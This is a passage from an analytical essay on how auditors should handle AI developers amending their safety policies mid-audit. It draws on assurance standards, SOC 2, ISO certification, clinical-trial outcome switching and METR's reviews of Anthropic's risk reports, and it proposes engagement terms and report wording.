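A change of policy doesn't by itself make the criteria unsuitable. The old and new versions can each have the five qualities for the part of the year when they applied. But if the auditor finds after starting work that some criteria are unsuitable, the IAASB requires the auditor to consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to reach one (a disclaimer).

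This gives an auditor a way to respond to a convenient revision. Suppose a developer rewrites a threshold halfway through the audit period so that it depends only on the chief executive's opinion. The change may be valid under the company's own procedure, but no auditor could reliably test the new rule. The auditor could report on the months under the old rule and give no conclusion on the rest.

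The auditor may not agree to change the terms of the engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence from before the change. A developer can therefore amend its policy whenever its board agrees, but it needs a reasonable justification to change the terms of the audit. Suppose it hired an auditor in March to test compliance with every version of the policy in force that year, then asked in August to drop the versions before July. The auditor could not agree just because a breach in April had been discovered. Even if the developer had a good reason, the auditor would have to take the evidence from April into account.

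The main advantage of ISAE 3000 for auditing AI developers is that it permits criteria a company wrote for itself. This is also a weakness, because an auditor who judges the neutrality of those criteria too leniently can certify that a company met a standard it had designed to be easy.

The IAASB has a newer standard, ISSA 5000, for sustainability reports, such as a company's figures for its emissions or its treatment of workers. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), the standard was issued in November 2024 and applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so 2027 will be the first year covered for a company that reports by calendar year. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000, General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* is meant for any sustainability topic, though it is doubtful that a developer's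 capability thresholds count as one.

Its treatment of comparative figures would be useful anyway. The auditor checks that last year's figures match the ones the company published then, or that the company has restated them properly. They also check that both years use the same criteria or, if they don't, that the company has disclosed the change and applied it correctly. A table of late evaluations in 2024 and 2025 would fail this check if the company had doubled the time limit between the two years without telling readers.

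### Reports on a service organisation's controls

Thousands of businesses may depend on the same payroll firm or cloud provider. They can't all send auditors to inspect it, so the provider hires one auditor and gives the report to its customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while a SOC 2 report covers security and related matters such as availability and privacy. Either can be type 1, which describes the controls on a single date, or type 2, which also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

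Controls often change during a type 2 period. The auditor and the provider deal with this in four steps:

1. The provider describes any significant changes in its account of the system.
2. The auditor asks about changes independently and reports any significant one that the provider left out.
3. If a control that the provider replaced was relevant to the audit, the auditor tests it, where possible, for the time it operated, and tests the new control from then on.
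4. If the auditor can't test the old control, perhaps because the records are gone, the auditor considers whether to modify the opinion.

Suppose a provider protected its servers with passwords until 30 April and with hardware keys afterwards. The auditor would test a sample of logins from before May against the password rules and a sample of later logins against the key rules. If the earlier sample failed, the report would list the failure, even though the provider had fixed the problem by the end of the year.

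This is the closest existing practice to judging each action by the version of the rule in force that day. It also suits AI developers because the audited company designs its own controls and makes its own promises to customers. An auditor who split the lapse on Anthropic's human feedback platforms at the date of the policy change would follow the same steps.

However, a service provider that replaces a control usually keeps the same objective. If it replaces passwords with hardware keys, both are meant to keep strangers out of the servers, and the auditor can ask whether each was good enough for that purpose. In a SOC 2 report, the AICPA sets the general criteria that the controls must satisfy, so the provider can't loosen them. An AI developer's safety policy contains both objectives and controls, and the developer can change either.

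Auditors would therefore have to separate controls from objectives. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons is a control, while protecting model weights from thieves who don't work for a state is an objective. If a developer swaps one classifier for another, the auditor can fairly easily follow the steps above. But Anthropic narrowed its objective in May 2025 when it excluded more insiders from its security standard, and an auditor who only tested the new controls from that date would miss the most important part of the change.

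The public rarely sees SOC 2 reports, since providers normally share them only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. An AI developer could be audited using the same testing method and still publish the report.

### Certification to a dated edition

Certificates for meeting a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security management, refer to a particular edition of the standard. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year in between. When ISO publishes a new edition, certificates for the old one remain valid for a time, because the International Accreditation Forum, which coordinated the bodies that oversee certifiers, set a timetable for the transition.

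| Date | Stage in the move from the 2013 edition to the 2022 edition |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | ISO published the new edition |
| 30 April 2024 | Deadline for certifiers to start using it for all first-time and renewal audits |
| 31 October 2025 | Remaining certificates for the 2013 edition expired or certifiers withdrew them |

The new edition cut the list of reference controls from 114 to 93, mostly by merging old ones, and added 11, including one on the use of cloud services. To transition, an organisation compared its system with the new text, updated its statement of which controls apply to it, and put any missing controls in place. The certifier then checked the work in a transition audit. Until October 2025, two firms could both hold the certificate while meeting different lists of controls, and customers could tell which list a firm met from the edition named on its certificate.

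This system is trustworthy because ISO's members write the standard, so a company that is about to fail an audit can't issue a new edition. Safety policies lack this protection because AI developers write their own. The timetable is also far too slow for safety policies, since Anthropic put all nine versions of its policy into effect in less than the three years this one transition takes.

Two parts of the system are still worth copying. Every published result should name the policy version it relates to, so that a statement like "complies with the Responsible Scaling Policy" always comes with a version number and date. Developers could also set short transition periods for unfinished work. For example, a team halfway through a month of tests when the policy changes could have 30 days to finish under the old text.

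A transition period makes sense mainly when the new version is stricter. If the new version is looser, the team can comply with both by meeting the old one.

### Clinical trials that switched outcomes

Medical researchers have a similar problem with rules that change after a test begins. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of seeming to work on any one outcome, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeming to work on at least one of 20. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can report that one and leave out the rest.

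Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how often published trials depart from their plans. In a project called COMPare, they checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the outcomes reported in the paper with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. They accepted a change if the paper declared it.

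Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to prompt a letter of correction to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 percent of the main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and each added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Only 29 trials had a publicly available full protocol from before the trial began.

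These figures don't show how many researchers meant to mislead. Some outcomes probably changed for good scientific reasons, and a change made before anyone has seen the results is much less worrying than one made afterwards. But readers can't tell these cases apart unless the paper declares the change and its date. All five journals had editors and reviewers who could have compared the paper with the registry entry, but they didn't catch most of the discrepancies.

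A developer that revises a threshold after testing a model is like a researcher who changes which outcome a study measures after seeing the data. The comparison is inexact because a developer usually changes one limit rather than choosing among twenty outcomes. But the developer may have more opportunity to get the result it wants, because a researcher still needs some outcome to be favorable, while a developer that knows its model scored 61 percent can pass it by setting the limit at 65.

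Auditors can use COMPare's method. They should keep a copy of each threshold from before the tests, compare it with the one in the final report, and ask for the date of the first test result anyone at the company saw. Doing this during the audit also helps, since the response to COMPare's letters suggests that corrections after publication are slow and often don't appear.

### One developer under every method

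A hypothetical developer promises to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores at or above a threshold on a test of hacking ability. The threshold is 50 percent until 30 June and 65 percent from 1 July. The developer releases a model that scores 58 percent in April and another that scores 61 percent in September, both without the stronger safeguards. An auditor then reviews the calendar year.

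| Method | April model (58%) | September model (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Restated as below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Non-financial assurance | Breach | Compliant |
| Type 2 report on controls | Failure of the old control | No failure, but no test of the new control |
| Certification, with a move to the new edition in December | Breach | Breach |
| Dual reporting | Breach at 50%, the limit in force; would comply at 65% | Complies at 65%, the limit in force; would breach at 50% |

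Under the accounting method, the developer reports that no model crossed the new threshold of 65 percent during the year. It also has to add a note saying that one model crossed the old threshold in each half of the year, and explaining why the new one is better. The auditor adds a paragraph that refers readers to the note. Without the note, it would appear that the developer never had a model that needed stronger safeguards.

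That result assumes that the threshold is a policy. Suppose the policy is instead to protect against models that can hack a typical company's network, and the test score only estimates that ability. If some of the questions had leaked onto the internet by July, newer models might score higher without being more capable, and the developer could reasonably raise the threshold to 65 percent. This would be a change of estimate, so the April model would still be above the old threshold and only the September model would benefit from the new one. The auditor should ask for evidence of the leak and an explanation of why it justifies an increase of 15 points rather than five.

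The result for non-financial assurance holds only if both thresholds are suitable criteria. If the auditor learns that the developer chose 65 percent because an early copy of the September model had scored 60, the new threshold isn't neutral. The auditor could then withdraw, give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give a conclusion. The finding of a breach in April would still hold, because the evidence for it predates the change.

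The September result gives the auditor no evidence for the type 2 report that the developer would have applied the stronger safeguards, because no model reached 65 percent after June and so the safeguards were not required in that period. The report should say that the new control had no occasion to operate. Since the old control failed the only time the auditor saw it tested, a reader might not want to assume that the new one works.

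The certification result depends on when the developer moves to the new edition. If the transition audit is in December, the certifier holds both models to 50 percent. If the developer had moved on 1 July, only the April model would be in breach. A real certification scheme would leave less room for abuse, because someone other than the developer would have written both editions.

Dual reporting keeps the verdicts under the version in force, one breach and one compliant release, and adds the results under the other version. Both models cross the old limit, and neither crosses the new one. Readers can see that measured ability rose by three points while breaches fell from one to zero, and that the September model passed only because the limit was raised.

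This takes little extra work when both versions use the same test, as they do here. It is harder if the developer has also replaced the test, because the auditor would have to run the old test on the September model or explain why no comparison is possible. Even in a year with six versions, the auditor can report one result for a model if it is the same under every version, and needs to show separate results only where they differ.

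## Engagement terms and the wording of the audit report

To report a result under two versions of a policy, an auditor needs copies of both versions, evidence from before the change, and permission to publish the comparison. The auditor should ask for these before the audit starts, because a developer that has just avoided a breach by amending its policy has little reason to agree afterwards.

Published proposals for AI audits leave most of this to the contract. Homewood and colleagues suggest that compliance reviews could take place at fixed intervals, after particular events or ad hoc. A policy change could count as an event, but they don't appear to say what a reviewer should do if the policy changes halfway through a review. They do note that some thresholds evolve through an unspecified process, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has met one. They cite OpenAI's first Preparedness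 Framework, from 2023, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how long an audit's findings stay valid. AI systems change constantly, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. It also proposes reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, adding reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. It doesn't appear to discuss what happens when the company changes the rules the auditor is applying, either.

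An expiry condition is useful in an audit report when the developer's policy may change. Suppose an auditor finds that Anthropic complied with version 3.1 of its policy from 2 to 28 April 2026. A later amendment can't overturn that finding, though new evidence could. If the auditor had instead written that Anthropic "complies with its policy", the statement would have needed checking again on 29 April, when version 3.2 took effect. Auditors should therefore write findings in the past tense with a version number, and treat any statement about present compliance as expired once the next version takes effect.

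### Terms to agree before the audit

The contract should name every version of the safety policy in force so far during the audit period and add each later version on its effective date. The auditor should keep a copy of each version and of any related documents that contain commitments, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. If the auditor turns the policy into a list of controls, each control should be labeled with the version and clause it came from, so that after an amendment the auditor has to revise only the controls that come from the changed clauses.

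Homewood and colleagues recommend a kick-off session between the reviewers and the company's staff. That session would be a good time for the company to write down how it interprets vague terms, before the auditor has seen any results. Such a note, if dated, would have helped with OpenAI's dispute over which models needed misalignment safeguards.

The parties also need to agree on a cut-off date, after which amendments don't affect the findings. For an audit of calendar 2026, this would naturally be 31 December. If the developer loosened a threshold in February 2027 and the auditor published in March, the report should mention the amendment in a note so that readers don't mistake the old text for the current one. But the developer couldn't use the amendment to reopen a finding it had seen in draft.

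The engagement terms should require the developer to send the auditor each draft amendment, with the reasons for it, no later than it goes to the board. Early notice lets the auditor collect evidence under the old rule while staff are still recording it. It also sets a date, so the auditor can ask what the developer knew about its next model at that time. If the developer has to close a gap in its safeguards urgently, it could send the draft the same day. The auditor would acknowledge the draft without approving it, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for a reply.

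The auditor also needs the right to describe any change that altered a result. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a report but not exert undue influence on its conclusions, and the contract could apply the same distinction to descriptions of a change. The contract should also cover short public statements about the audit. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition, and at the middle level the company publishes only the overall result and shares a summary report privately with key stakeholders. A company that announced only that it was "compliant" could omit that it had passed because of an amendment. The contract could require any public statement of the result to name the versions and mention such amendments.

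The auditor should be able to withdraw if the developer withholds drafts, refuses access to records from before a change, narrows the audit to avoid a finding or rewrites its criteria so that nobody can test them. Assurance standards already give auditors a basis for responding to the last two. The auditor should also be free to announce the withdrawal and give the reason, because otherwise the developer could hire another auditor without anyone knowing why the first one left.

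Auditing several versions of a policy takes more work, so the contract should say who pays for it. With a fixed fee, the auditor bears the cost of each amendment and has a reason to skip comparing the versions. An hourly rate avoids this but makes a frequently revised policy more expensive to audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, which may make them reluctant to insist on terms the client dislikes. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These standard terms should include the ones on policy changes, since otherwise a developer could choose an auditor who doesn't ask for them.

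### What METR did when the report changed

METR has reviewed documents that changed during the review, although these were Anthropic's risk reports and not the policy itself. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR noted that both the report and the review had gone through several revisions. In 2026 it began publishing separate reviews of the earlier and later versions.

The first pair concerned the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared its report on 11 February. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points and sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised version of its report on 3 March. In its second review, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had said that Anthropic should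 state more clearly, preferably in a testable form, which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

METR's overall conclusion in both reviews was that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR advised readers to use its review of the February text, the version of the report that Anthropic originally submitted.

The second pair was METR's two May reviews of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR sent Anthropic both on 27 April, before the company had revised the section. They differed mainly over a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company had reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which the survey described as being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in the original review and removed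 it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Someone who read only the updated review's summary would learn that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but would miss the correction, which appears only in the notes and the appendix. This is a good reason to recommend the original, as METR again did. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

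METR's method would need adapting for a changed policy, because METR judged two texts by the same standards, namely whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed with the claims. METR removed issues that Anthropic had fixed or that METR expected it to fix. A developer that loosens a rule may not have fixed anything, so the auditor should keep the original finding and add the result under the new rule. METR's advice on which review to read and its appendix listing the differences would be just as useful for a changed policy.

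Anthropic's policy also changed while METR was working on each pair. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day before METR sent its draft on sabotage. Version 3.1 reworded the automated research threshold on 2 April, between METR's list of disagreements and its draft review. Unlike METR, a compliance reviewer would have needed to state in every finding which text of the report and which version of the policy it referred to.

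### Who could veto or redact METR's reviews

The terms on which METR published its work changed during 2026.

| Publication | Could a company block it? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage reviews, March | Yes | METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| Reviews of automated research, May | Yes | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but a company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its information | Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information |
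| Misalignment review, October | Yes | None |
| Automated research review and study, November | METR mentions only a right to redact | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the study |

Anthropic never used its veto in the cases that METR published. METR wrote in both the March and May reviews that it wanted to move towards terms that allowed redactions but not vetoes. The October review was still done under the old kind of terms, although Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. Anthropic had by then announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that this access covered six METR staff and that Anthropic had no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

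For the November study, METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. It had the same right in its review of Anthropic's August verdict on the automated research threshold. Under terms like these, a developer couldn't stop an auditor from comparing two published versions of a policy, but it could still redact internal evidence about why it made the change, such as a test result from the week before. The auditor should at least be able to say that such evidence existed and whether it affected the finding.

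Formal rights don't remove all the pressure on an evaluator. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. The companies could also have quietly withdrawn from this pilot. An auditor could easily leave out a comment on the convenient timing of an amendment, because such a comment is unflattering and hard to prove. If the contract requires the auditor to list the dates of every relevant amendment, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether mentioning them is worth straining its relationship with the company.

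OpenAI agreed to somewhat different terms with the evaluator Apollo Research in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. An auditor working under such terms should ask for dated documents about an amendment, because it may be unable to publish the reasons that staff give in conversation.

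### Wording for four results

The examples below concern a hypothetical company. Version 4 of its policy, in force until 30 June, required it to evaluate each model within 90 days of the previous evaluation. Version 5, in force from 1 July, allows 180 days. Both versions also require the company to evaluate any "significantly more capable" model before releasing it.

If the company complied under both versions, the auditor can be brief:

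> The company evaluated Model A on 12 September, 80 days after the previous evaluation. This complied with version 5, which was in force and allows 180 days. It would also have complied with version 4, which allowed 90 days.

The second result needs more context, because the company passed only under the new version:

> The company evaluated Model B on 20 November, 140 days after the previous evaluation. This complied with version 5, which was in force and allows 180 days between evaluations, but would not have complied with version 4, which allowed 90. The board approved the longer interval on 20 June, when one evaluation was already overdue.

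The auditor doesn't accuse the company of changing the rule to avoid a breach, since the company may have had a good reason for the longer interval. If the company recorded that reason before 20 June, the auditor should add it to the report.

People may describe a third kind of result as a breach that the company cured by amending its policy. The word "cured" is too generous, because the amendment doesn't change what the company did before it:

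> The company breached version 4 by not evaluating Model C by 1 June. The evaluation was still overdue on 1 July, when version 5 extended the interval. The new interval, counted from the previous evaluation, ended on 30 August. The company completed the evaluation on 10 August, 70 days after the original deadline. The amendment gave the company more time from 1 July but did not remedy the earlier breach.

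An auditor should say that a company remedied a breach only if the company did what the old rule required, even if late. Here the company eventually evaluated the model, so the auditor could say that it remedied the breach on 10 August. If the company had only repealed the requirement, the auditor would have had no remedy to report.

Sometimes the text is too ambiguous for a verdict. Homewood and colleagues accept that a reviewer may be unable to determine compliance because of insufficient information, and the same wording can cover an unclear rule:

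> The company released Model D on 14 May without a new evaluation. The auditor could not determine whether this complied with version 4, which required one for any "significantly more capable" model. Model D was significantly more capable than the model it replaced, but not significantly more capable than the company's best existing model. Version 4 did not specify which comparison to make, and the auditor found no pre-release record of how the company interpreted the requirement. Version 5 specifies a comparison with the company's best existing model.

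Before using this wording, the auditor should check whether the company complied under each reasonable reading of the commitment. If Model D had been less capable than both existing models, the company would have complied under either reading and the ambiguity wouldn't matter. If the parties agreed at the start to read unclear terms against the developer, the auditor should report a breach instead. The auditor should also say whether unclear text or missing evidence prevented a conclusion, because the company can fix the text in the next version but may never recover a lost record.

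Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The list of versions and their dates belongs under scope, so that readers see it before the results. These four results would be better reported individually than summed up in an overall verdict of "largely compliant": the company complied twice, in one case only because of an amendment, breached its policy once, and released one model under a rule too unclear to judge.

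### Objections to auditing the change

Some developers may object that fixed versions discourage improvement. Suppose the company had instead shortened the interval between evaluations from 180 days to 90 in July. An evaluation in April, 120 days after the previous one, would have complied at the time but fallen short of the new rule. Reporting both results could make a company that raised its standards look worse than one that left them unchanged. The auditor can avoid this by first giving the verdict under the version in force at the time, and by stating that the later version is stricter.

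Cost is harder to deal with, because a developer may save its changes for January if each amendment makes the audit more expensive. Waiting would do little harm if the change only corrected a phrase, but it might leave a serious gap in the policy for months. However, the developer can adopt a stronger safeguard before writing it into the policy.

Exposure may also push developers towards vague promises. A company can't easily breach a commitment to act "as appropriate", and it may never need to amend one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't currently make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing may be premature because there is little settled science on loss of control. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of very vague commitments could become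 box-ticking exercises.

An auditor can respond by reporting how many commitments in each version were testable. If the auditor could test 30 of 40 commitments in the old version but only 22 of 40 in the new one, readers would learn that the commitments had become less testable, which a list of breaches wouldn't show. Homewood and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers identify commitments that need more detail. But this is only a partial solution, because it depends on customers, investors or regulators caring about the number. If they don't, a developer will still find vague promises safer. A law that required specific commitments would probably do more to discourage vague promises than any term in an audit contract.

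An auditor who comments on a draft amendment may later have to judge the company's conduct under wording they helped write. METR faced a version of this problem when it reviewed a sabotage report that Anthropic had revised in response to METR's comments. METR published both reviews and listed the differences, so readers could see some of its influence. Auditors could likewise publish any comments they make on a draft policy. They could also comment only on whether a clause is testable and leave the company to decide how strict it should be.

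Brundage and colleagues would give auditors a larger role, letting them define evaluation metrics and criteria and judge companies against regulations and industry best practices as well as the companies' own policies. Outside standards help when a developer keeps changing its policy, because the developer can't amend them. But an auditor who finds that a company fell short of best practice hasn't shown that it broke a promise. The audit report should give the two findings separately, so that a company can't answer criticism of a weak new rule by pointing out that it followed the rule.
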